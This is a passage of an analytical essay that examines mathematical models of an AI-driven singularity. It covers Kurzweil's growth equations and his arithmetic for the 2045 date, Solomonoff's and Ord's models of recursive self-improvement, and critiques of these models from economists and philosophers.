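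Some economists have drawn a different conclusion from the impossibility of infinite knowledge. In a paper Sandberg describes, they considered only power laws and required knowledge to be finite at all future dates and to reach zero only in the infinite past. Only the plain exponential met both conditions. Sandberg objects that nobody should expect a simple model to hold for all time, and his objection applies equally to Kurzweil's use of the argument.

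### Do the twentieth-century data show a double exponential?

Kurzweil's second reason is that the trends match a double exponential. The falling doubling times suggest growth faster than a plain exponential, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) also found this in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They analysed six historical trends in the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and could reject the exponential hypothesis in all six. But this does not establish a double exponential, since doubling times also fall under the exponential of t squared and the hyperbola.

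Kurzweil's data do not clearly separate a double exponential from a power law with a distant singularity either. A rough calculation with his own figures shows how close the two can be. He gives a doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950, two years for 1950 to 1966, and one year at the time of the essay. Placing the first two figures at the midpoints of their periods gives doubling times of three years in 1930, two in 1958 and one in 2001.

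A double exponential that matches the first and last of these figures has a doubling time of 1.9 years in 1958. A power law with an exponent of about 1.04, fitted to the same two figures, gives 2.2 years. Kurzweil's rounded figure of two years lies between them, so it does not distinguish between the two laws. But the power law reaches infinity in about 2036, so his data are compatible with a mathematical singularity nine years before his metaphorical one, although nobody should believe that date as a forecast.

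More data of the same kind would help only partly, because the integral test depends on how W grows at every level up to infinity. As Ord notes, measurements over a limited range can't settle that without strong assumptions about the form of the law. For example, a process could have returns typical of a power law for a century and then slow down just enough to stay finite.

The record can also be described without a second exponential. *What Next?*, a paper on research goals for information technology, describes computing performance per dollar as three successive growth curves. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years on the first curve, from 1890 to 1960, and every 2.3 years on the second, from 1955 to 1985. In such a series, growth speeds up when one technology replaces another but need not speed up in between. Kurzweil gives a doubling time of three years for much of the period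 in which *What Next?* gives seven, so even the size of the early acceleration depends on which machines and prices one counts.

### Does knowledge grow like the value of a network?

Only the third reason supports W ln W in particular, and Kurzweil bases it on the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, had proposed that the value of a network with n members grows as n^2, because each member can connect to all the others. Kurzweil considered this an overstatement. If the Internet doubled in size, he wrote, its value to him would increase but would not double. He estimated that the value to each user grows as log n, so the total value to all n users grows as n log n.

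Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) argued against n^2 in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, and CNET News' *Researchers* (2005) reports that they proposed the same formula, n log n, instead. Under their rule, joining two networks of 1,048,576 members each would increase the total value by only 5%, while under Metcalfe's it would double. They reasoned that not all connections are equally valuable. This is surely right, since most people will never contact most other members of a large network.

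But the question is still open. *Metcalfe's Law*, an online overview of the debate, calls Odlyzko and Tilly's arguments flawed and finds that data from companies such as Facebook and Tencent fit Metcalfe's rule well. It adds that Tilly has not changed his mind. The disagreement matters for Kurzweil's analogy because he puts knowledge in the place of n. The n log n rule then gives the growth law W ln W, which stays finite, while n^2 gives W^2, which reaches infinity.

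Even if n log n is right about networks, it measures a network's value to its users. Kurzweil's equation requires the rate at which knowledge grows, and he gives no reason why the two should follow the same formula. A network could become more valuable without producing discoveries any faster, for instance by letting people shop or watch films together.

Ord suggests a version based on research. Suppose W is the number of AI systems doing research, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of W because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Multiplying W by each system's contribution gives W log W. Ord considers this plausible, and worked it out before discovering that Kurzweil had justified the formula by splitting it in a similar way. Unlike the original analogy, this version at least describes a process that produces knowledge.

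It also depends on the other effects being absent or cancelling out. If ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, or if researchers duplicate one another's work, the factor W might become W^0.9. The logarithm can't make up for that indefinitely, so growth would eventually be slower than exponential. If instead the benefits of a larger research community rose as even a small power of its size, growth would reach infinity in finite time. Ord therefore considers W log W a narrow target. He also has an argument for finite growth that doesn't rely on W log W. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can take place before any date.

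## Could AI that improves AI reach a literal infinity?

To become infinitely capable by a given date, AI systems would have to go through infinitely many rounds of improvement. Mathematically, this can happen in a finite time if the rounds get shorter quickly enough, as in the series Chalmers traced to Solomonoff, where each interval is half as long as the last and they total four years. The sum is correct, but the schedule is absurd by the 31st doubling of computing speed, which would have to take about 0.06 seconds, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips.

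### Solomonoff's infinity

The four-year series is a simplified version of a model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years as long as only people do the research. Once there were enough AI systems to match the world's computer scientists, the research effort would be twice as large and the doubling time would fall to two years. In his equations, c is the size of the research community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on AI researchers:

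dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = a c

Both c and x start at 1, and a is 0.173, which gives the four-year doubling time if c stays at 1. Together the equations give dc/dt = a(c^2 - 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R.

An R of 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy AI systems equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that infinity would then come after 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending it would come after 11.11 years, and at a hundredth after 21.51. (An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.)

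He estimated that the hardware for one human-level machine cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand of them, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. He expected the price of all ten thousand to fall to 100 million dollars in forty years. If ten million dollars a year were spent from then on, the infinity would come about 11 years later, in about 2036.

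Solomonoff did not take this literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He suggested that a community of that size might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year.

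### The exponent in recent growth models

Recent models usually express the feedback as dA/dt = k A^r, where A is some measure of AI and k sets the pace. The exponent r describes the returns to improvement, since doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r. This is the power law from Kurzweil's appendix, and it reaches infinity whenever r is above 1, because each doubling of A then takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

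*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) derives an equation of this kind by assuming that AI replaces people in every research task. New ideas then come from existing ideas and machines, which can both accumulate, whereas the number of human researchers grows slowly. In the paper's simplest version, r is 1 + φ, where φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones, so any φ above zero leads to infinity.

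They also found that automating only some tasks could be enough, provided machines can substitute for people fairly easily in the rest. (Jones has since marked one step of that proof as wrong and credits Phil Trammell with a correct one.) If substitution is harder, the remaining human work limits growth, and growth rates don't explode.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, which reaches infinity. They class Kurzweil's 2045 forecast as Type I and Vinge's 1993 essay as Type II, although Vinge gave no equation that would settle which type it describes. Their example of Type I is an economy that has automated the production of all goods while technology improves at a steady rate. Its growth rate rises exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential.

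Models of AI research often start from a less generous assumption, that ideas get harder to find. Ord shows how an infinity can return even so. He begins with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1-β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would be slower than exponential. But in a 2026 model that Ord describes, Tom Davidson and colleagues let A stand for the efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people. A fixed stock of computers then supplies research labour in proportion to A, so L rises with A and the exponent becomes r = 1 + λ - β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

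Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, A reaches 3,125 after four years and infinity after five. With the values of λ and β swapped, r is 0.8, and A reaches only 19 after four years and never becomes infinite. Exponential growth would take A to 55 in the same four years. Small errors in estimating λ and β can therefore change the prediction from infinity to slower-than-exponential growth.

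In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) models AI taking over AI research from human engineers. At first, the engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. Once AI reaches the human level, it improves itself, and the equation for its level, A, becomes dA/dt = k A^2. If AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, it reaches the human level in ten years, and the equation gives an infinite level 2.2 years later. Kendiukhov offers these numbers as an illustration and accepts that AI can't reach infinity in practice. He thinks the infinity is still useful for marking a change from one kind of growth to another.

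An infinite A may not mean infinite intelligence in these models. When A measures efficiency, an infinite value means an unlimited supply of researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its alternative model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently AI does them. Ord treats the labour model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

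### Improvement comes in rounds

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a company trains a model, the model helps design its successor, and the successor must be trained before it can help in turn. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. He compares the process to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a continuous equation to describe well, but rounds of AI research can last months or years.

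Ord therefore models capability as a series of steps, A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, where round n takes a time T_n. He proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum, T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ..., to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
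- A passes every finite level if the rounds go on for ever.

The table gives examples in which A starts at 1.

| Length of round n, in years | Change to A in round n | Time for infinitely many rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds A^2 | infinite | finite at every date |
| 1/n | multiplies A by 2^A | infinite | finite at every date |
| 1/2^n | adds 1 | 1 year | infinite after 1 year |
| 1/2^n | adds 1/2^n | 1 year | levels off at 2 |

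If each round takes one year and adds A^2 to capability A, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over three million. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A^2, it would have reached infinity after one year. If round n instead takes 1/n years and the gains are far larger, A has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years. But a million rounds take about 14 years, and the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many rounds have taken place.

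A can become infinite in a finite time even if each round adds only 1, provided each round takes half as long as the one before. Ord gives a more extreme case, in which round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. A would gain about 69 in the first 50 years, yet it would become infinite after about 100.6 years. If the rounds shorten so slowly that their total length is infinite, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

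In the series based on Solomonoff's model, each round takes half as long as the one before, but a slower speed-up can also fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. Moravec found that a quadratic speed-up is enough, with the tenth generation of machines working 100 times as fast as the first. If the first round took two years, infinitely many rounds would take about 3.3 years in total. With a linear speed-up, where the tenth generation works ten times as fast as the first, infinitely many rounds would take infinitely long.

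Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the table's first example, every round takes a year, but by the fifth year A is doubling about every 34 days, and its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. A forecaster who saw only the doubling times might expect A to become infinite by some date, which can't happen when every round takes a year.

### A floor, then a ceiling

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already redesign its scaffold, the software that organizes its work, in seconds. But improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. A system that only rewrote its scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes. In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered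 AI systems that shorten the training of their successors, but Ord notes that they did not claim this could go on indefinitely.

Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out infinity. Suppose that A doubles in every round, the first round takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop shrinking after a little over nine years. At the ten-year mark A is about nine billion times its starting level, and from then on it grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 each year.

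Ord considers a sequence like this quite plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, the rounds shorten and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as capability approaches a ceiling. He assumes that each round improves A by a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth in the third stage would be linear.

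The ceiling might be well below perfect intelligence. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computation, and the best possible neural network may be less capable than other kinds of program running on the same chips. Training data may lack knowledge that people rarely write down. Expansion through space is slow, so a civilization confined to one star would wait a long time for more energy and matter.

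The argument from generation time is strong because it works for any minimum time per round, however short, and some delay seems unavoidable in any physical process. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how fast A could grow. If every round took one second and doubled A, A would double about 31 million times a year, so in practice the ceiling would limit growth long before the minimum time had a noticeable effect.

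### Infinities that do no harm

Some quantities can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time between a system's failures. If an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month, it fails once in 100 tasks after nine months, once in 1,000 after 9.9 months, and not at all after ten months. The average number of tasks between failures after t months is 100/(10 - t), a hyperbola that becomes infinite at ten months. Over the same period, the success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

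Ord compares this to the infinity at the event horizon in the first mathematical description of a black hole. Physicists later worked out that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates, but that the infinity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates.

A widely used measure of AI progress has a similar property. METR, an American organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system never failed at tasks of the kind tested, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or be unable to keep learning as it worked. METR could not observe an infinite time horizon, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours.

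The timelines model released with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, can produce an infinity of this sort. In one version of the model, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.15. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten times the time the first one takes. If the first doubling takes four months, task length becomes infinite after 40 months. A system that begins with one-hour tasks would handle tasks of about 500 working years after 35 months, and tasks of any length five months later.

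This infinity is not absurd as a statement about reliability, but its date depends heavily on the assumed percentage. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10% less, infinity comes after 80 months rather than 40, and if the doubling time is constant, it never comes. The curve also doesn't explain how AI research would speed up. Ord doubts that a rising time horizon would itself shorten the rounds of improvement, since it measures how long a system can work rather than how fast.

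### Is the feedback strong enough?

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity. He argued that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially over time, and that even most super-exponential growth would not reach infinity. Ruling out infinity does not settle whether AI research will speed up much.

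The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. His figures count against Felten's generalization, as do the long-run trends in information technology that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues analysed. Neither shows that growth can become infinite, and Christiano also expected limits to stop growth rates from rising for ever. He asked whether growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity.

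In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the more modest claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an unusual forecast needs strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it. He criticizes, among others, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18. Bostrom supported the model by assuming that computing power had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

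Thorstad cites the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling of hardware capacity every two years, continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into it. Other fields followed the same pattern. In drug development, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with AI systems wouldn't remove it.

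This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but the chip figures don't rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling rose only 18-fold. If the supply of AI researchers grew in proportion to chip capacity, it would grow much faster than the difficulty of their work. In Ord's version of the equation, β would be only about a fifth of λ, and r would be above 1.

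That reply assumes that research needs only labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same feedback loop but notes that AI researchers also need computing power for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow them down. Thorstad illustrates the general point with an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot. However fast the nine-tenths become, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. By the same arithmetic, if one month of a ten-month round of AI development cannot be shortened, each generation will take at least a month. Aghion and colleagues draw a similar lesson for whole economies, where growth may depend on what is essential but hard to improve.

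Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow progress. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits are hard to cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These obstacles matter most for explosions that rely on better hardware. An explosion in software could continue on existing chips until it ran short of better algorithms, and nobody knows how much algorithms can still improve.

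Thorstad's remaining argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, such as in chess and Go ratings. Ord points out that Elo chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Thorstad can still reply that anyone who claims exponential growth in intelligence should say what they are measuring, and why an increase in it would make AI systems proportionately better at designing their successors.

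*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a ratio that compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the ratio is below 1, the effects of each improvement weaken from one cycle to the next. When it is above 1, they grow until the length of a development cycle limits the pace or rising difficulty ends the process. The paper also finds that companies sharing their improvements could together push the ratio above 1 even if none of them would alone.

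Economists have not yet settled how strong the feedback is. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but a faster pace is not necessarily self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes feedback from the economy in one version of its model, but leaves for future work an empirical estimate of when acceleration would sustain itself in that version. Economists also have yet to measure the returns to research when inputs change at unusual rates, which are the returns that would matter most in an explosion.

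Weak feedback could still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of human-speed progress every year.

### Kurzweil's finite growth without his equations

Kurzweil was probably right that growth will stay finite, but Ord's argument gives a better reason than Kurzweil's own. Kurzweil kept infinity out of his model by choosing the growth law W ln W. If improvement comes in rounds of a fixed minimum length, he did not need that law. Even the W^2 law, which reaches infinity in finite time in a continuous equation, then produces only a double exponential.

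The same argument doesn't support a double exponential that continues to 2045. In the sequence Ord finds plausible, growth speeds up only while the rounds are getting shorter, then returns to a plain exponential.

The chip data from Bloom and colleagues challenge Kurzweil's equations more directly. In his model with growing resources, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the resources the world devotes to computing. If research effort is a fair proxy for those resources, an 18-fold increase in effort should have made chips improve about 18 times as fast. Instead, that increase was needed just to keep the doubling time roughly constant. Kurzweil could answer that he measures the price-performance of computing rather than the number of transistors on a chip, but he would still need to explain why his equation has no term for ideas getting harder to find.

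None of these models points to 2045 in particular. Solomonoff's assumptions lead to about 2036, and Kendiukhov's illustration, counted from its publication, leads to about 2032. The dates differ because the two put different guesses into similar equations. Ord gives no date. To get one from his model, a forecaster would need to know the current generation time, how far it can fall, how much each round adds and where the ceiling is. Kurzweil instead based his date on the growth of computing power per dollar.

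## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2045?

The 2045 date comes from a short calculation in the third chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a human brain, multiplied it by the number of people, and worked out when the world would be adding far more computing power than that every year. Nearly every figure is a round power of ten. The result depends mostly on how fast he expected computing to get cheaper.

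### The calculation

Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps). He takes 10^16 cps to be enough to reproduce what one brain does, so ten billion people, a rounded-up world population, have 10^26 cps between them.

On the machine side, he wrote that the world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computing and would be spending $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000. By the mid-2040s, he expected each lot to buy 10^26 cps, which is as much as all human brains put together. The new computing power added in a year would be

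10^26 cps × 10^9 = 10^35 cps

and 10^35 is a billion times 10^26. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, gives the same criterion: the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

The same method gives a much earlier date for machines to match humanity. Kurzweil wrote that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10^17 cps, so a trillion dollars would add 10^26 cps a year. He declined to call this the singularity because it would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". In the question-and-answer piece he calls human-level machine intelligence "just the precursor" and places the singularity later, after machines have been redesigning themselves in ever shorter cycles. But his calculation compares only amounts of hardware and does not include these redesign cycles.

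His reason for rejecting the early 2030s is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the passage, where he argues that machines with the same capacity as people would be more powerful. He says they would combine human pattern recognition with accurate memory and shared skills, and would always run at full capacity, while humanity uses its 10^26 cps poorly.

The figure of 10^17 cps is the cautious end of Kurzweil's range. He thought that by using chips specialized for the task and idle computers on the Internet, $1,000 would probably buy about 10^20 cps in the early 2030s. Yearly production would then be a thousand times humanity's capacity, although he describes the whole range as roughly equal to that capacity.

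### The curve behind the date

Kurzweil published a formula for the price of computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix that contains his growth equations:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year - 1900)/100) - 11)

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his twentieth-century data. For 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power 0, which gives 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6 - 11, or -5. A thousand dollars therefore bought 10^-5 calculations per second (cps), or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the exponent of 10 is 20.4 - 11, or 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion cps.

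The appendix lists three dates from the curve. A thousand dollars buys one human brain's worth of computing around 2023, one cent buys the same amount around 2037, and $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. The 2045 calculation depends on the last of these conditions, which the curve reaches about four years after 2045.

For 2045, the formula gives 10^24.4, or about 2.4 × 10^24 cps for $1,000. Kurzweil did not publish this value, which is 41 times less than the 10^26 he used. At a trillion dollars a year, new computing power in 2045 would be about 24 million times humanity's capacity rather than a billion times. The table gives further values calculated from the formula at the same annual spending.

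| Year | cps for $1,000 | Doubling time | New computing in the year, compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 10.9 months | 0.1 times |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 10.0 months | 28 times |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9.2 months | 12,000 times |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8.3 months | 24 million times |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7.9 months | 1.4 billion times |

The book's third chapter contains the same discrepancy. A few pages before he sets the date, Kurzweil writes that $1,000 of computing will exceed the power of all human brains by 2050, which agrees with the formula. In the passage on the singularity, he moves this to the mid-2040s without explaining why.

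He may again have been counting on the specialized chips and idle computers. He credits the chips with up to a thousandfold improvement and the idle computers with a factor of 100 to 1,000, so either would more than cover the missing factor of 41. Higher spending would help less. If spending rose tenfold between 2005 and 2030, as he expected, and kept growing at that rate, it would be about $4 trillion in 2045. The multiple would then be about 96 million, and it would reach a billion in 2047.

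His spending figures are also inconsistent. He puts spending at just over $100 billion a year in 2005 in the chapter, but at "already about one trillion dollars per year" in the appendix. On this curve, the tenfold difference moves the date by only about two years.

The four-year error is a reason not to treat 2045 as a precise result. It is small for a forecast made 40 years ahead, though, and Kurzweil's argument would have worked just as well with "around 2049".

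### How fast is "finite but fast"?

The formula also gives the rate of the growth that Kurzweil called finite but extraordinarily large. The exponent rises each year by 6 × 3.4^((year - 1900)/100) × ln(3.4)/100, which is 0.433 in 2045. Computing power per dollar is therefore growing by a factor of 10^0.433, or 2.7, a year at that point, and doubling about every eight months.

Nothing unusual happens to the curve in 2045. The yearly growth factor is 2.68 in 2044, 2.71 in 2045 and 2.74 in 2046. In 2000 it was already 1.78.

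Growth of 2.7 times a year is fast, but not obviously too fast for people to follow. In 2045, the same money would buy nearly three times as much computing as a year earlier. In 2000 it bought nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and people coped with that. If 2045 is different, it must be because of what the accumulated computing power can do.

The curve is finite at every date, but it can't hold for the whole century. Kurzweil quotes an estimate by MIT professor Seth Lloyd that the laws of physics limit a one-kilogram computer to about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The formula passes that figure around 2090 and gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100. At that point, $1,000 would have to buy some 46,000 tonnes of matter, all computing at the physical limit. In 2045 the curve is still far below Lloyd's limit, so physics alone does not rule out the date.

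### How much computing does a brain do?

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up simulations of small regions. One estimate came from Moravec, the roboticist whose growth equations appear above. The image-processing part of the retina, which weighs about 0.02 grams, detects edges and movement ten million times a second. Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier, so at the same rate per gram, matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

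Another estimate came from Lloyd Watts, who built software models of human hearing. He calculated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 cps. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again suggests about 10^14 cps for the whole brain. The third estimate used a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation needed 10^8 cps, or 10^4 for each neuron, so a whole brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 cps.

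Kurzweil took the agreement between these results as support for the method, then used 10^16 to be on the safe side. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, particularly because one estimate scales by weight and the others by number of neurons. But all three assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing, per gram or per neuron, as the modelled part. The modelled parts handle sight, hearing and (mostly) movement. Nobody had a working simulation of a region known for language or planning, so none of the estimates is based on such a region.

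In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had reached nearly the same figure by counting connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 cps. He used the same price curve and listed the same dates of 2023, 2037 and 2049, since a factor of two moves them by less than a year.

All these figures are for functional simulation, which reproduces what a brain region does without copying every detail of how the region works. Copying a particular person's mind might require simulating the parts of individual neurons. Kurzweil estimated that this would take about 1,000 calculations for each signal between neurons, or 10^19 cps for the brain.

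In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered copying a brain at several levels of detail. For the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible, they projected requirements of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 floating-point operations per second, according to AI Impacts (2015). These figures are not directly comparable to Kurzweil's 10^16, because a machine could match a brain's abilities without copying it. They show how much the estimate depends on what the machine is supposed to reproduce.

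The next table shows when Kurzweil's formula would meet the billionfold criterion for each estimate. The table assumes ten billion people and a trillion dollars of spending a year, and counts one calculation as one floating-point operation, which is only roughly true.

| Computing needed per brain | Basis of the estimate | Date of the billionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 cps | Retina and hearing | 2044 |
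| 10^16 cps | Kurzweil's working figure | 2049 |
| 10^18 cps | Least detailed of the three emulations | 2053 |
| 10^19 cps | Kurzweil's detailed simulation | 2055 |
| 10^22 cps | Intermediate emulation | 2061 |
| 10^25 cps | Most detailed of the three emulations | 2066 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100 billion, but the dates differ by only 22 years. At the curve's 2045 pace, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by 2.3 years. Kurzweil wrote in the book that the singularity would come about 8, 15 or 21 years later if his estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, a million or a billion. His published formula gives shorter delays of about 6, 12 and 18 years.

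So critics of the 10^16 figure are disputing one of the less important numbers in the forecast, at least as long as growth follows the projected curve.

### The pace matters more than the brain

The date is much more sensitive to how quickly computing gets cheaper. The formula's values for 1900 and 2000 differ by a factor of 10^14.4. A plain exponential through the same two points would double every 2.1 years and reach 10^26 cps for $1,000 in about 2115. The double exponential reaches it in late 2048, about 66 years earlier.

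That comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because doubling times did shorten during the century and a plain exponential fits his data badly. A milder test uses the formula up to some date and then holds the doubling time constant. If the acceleration had stopped in 2000, with a doubling time of 14.5 months, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps around 2066. If it had stopped in 2023, the date would be 2053, only about four years later than with continued acceleration.

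Most of the effect therefore comes from acceleration that should already have happened by 2023, when the formula gives a doubling time of under 11 months. A longer doubling time would delay the date, possibly by decades. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 cps per $1,000 takes about 33 doublings. Starting in 2023, that would take until 2056 with a doubling every year, or until 2089 with one every two years. Both dates assume that $1,000 bought 10^16 cps in 2023, which would have to be checked against the hardware record.

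A slower pace would also make errors in the brain estimate matter more. With a constant doubling time of one year, a thousandfold underestimate delays the date by ten years, and with a doubling time of two years, it delays the date by twenty. Kurzweil says that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, which is correct for his curve but depends on the acceleration the curve assumes.

### Why a billion?

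The billionfold criterion has no comparable evidence behind it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument with page references to the book, describes the 2045 date as an extrapolation of hardware trends combined with a guess about how much computing would greatly disrupt society. It finds no clear reason why producing a billion times humanity's computing capacity each year should bring a transformation when producing an amount equal to that capacity would not.

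Kurzweil uses more than one number even within the chapter. Earlier in the chapter, he defines the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". On his own curve, a trillionfold expansion comes about six years after a billionfold one. The table shows when yearly production would reach various multiples of humanity's capacity, under his formula and under three constant doubling times. The constant-rate projections start from 10^16 cps for $1,000 in 2023, and all the projections assume spending of a trillion dollars a year.

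| Multiple of all human brains | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
| A thousand | 2034 | 2036 | 2041 | 2050 |
| A million | 2042 | 2046 | 2054 | 2070 |
| A billion | 2049 | 2056 | 2067 | 2089 |
| A trillion | 2055 | 2066 | 2081 | 2109 |

Kurzweil's formula can give a date between 2026 and 2055, depending on the multiple chosen. A thousand, a million and a trillion are as round as a billion, and Kurzweil gives no evidence about what changes from one to the next, so his choice of a billion is a judgement about how much is enough.

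AI Impacts suggests a more defensible reading, in which the billion is an upper bound. Someone might not know how much machine intelligence it takes to transform the world, but might feel sure that a billion times the combined capacity of all living people would be more than enough. That would explain why the number is so large. However, the claim would then be that the singularity will have happened by about 2045, which a transformation in 2032 would also satisfy. Kurzweil ruled that reading out when he wrote that the early 2030s "will not represent the Singularity".

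Even as an upper bound, the calculation assumes that the machines are intelligent. Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and treated software as a separate problem, which he expected researchers to solve in the 2020s by studying the brain. The calculation also counts all the world's spending on computing as spending on intelligence, including computing used for ordinary tasks such as payroll. If only 1% of the new capacity ran anything comparable to human thought, his curve would reach the billionfold level in 2053 instead of 2049.

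### Why one year's production?

AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares all the human brains that exist at one time with only the machines made in a single year. The natural comparison would be with all the computers in use. AI Impacts thinks a year's production and the total in use are probably similar in practice, provided that hardware lasts only a few years.

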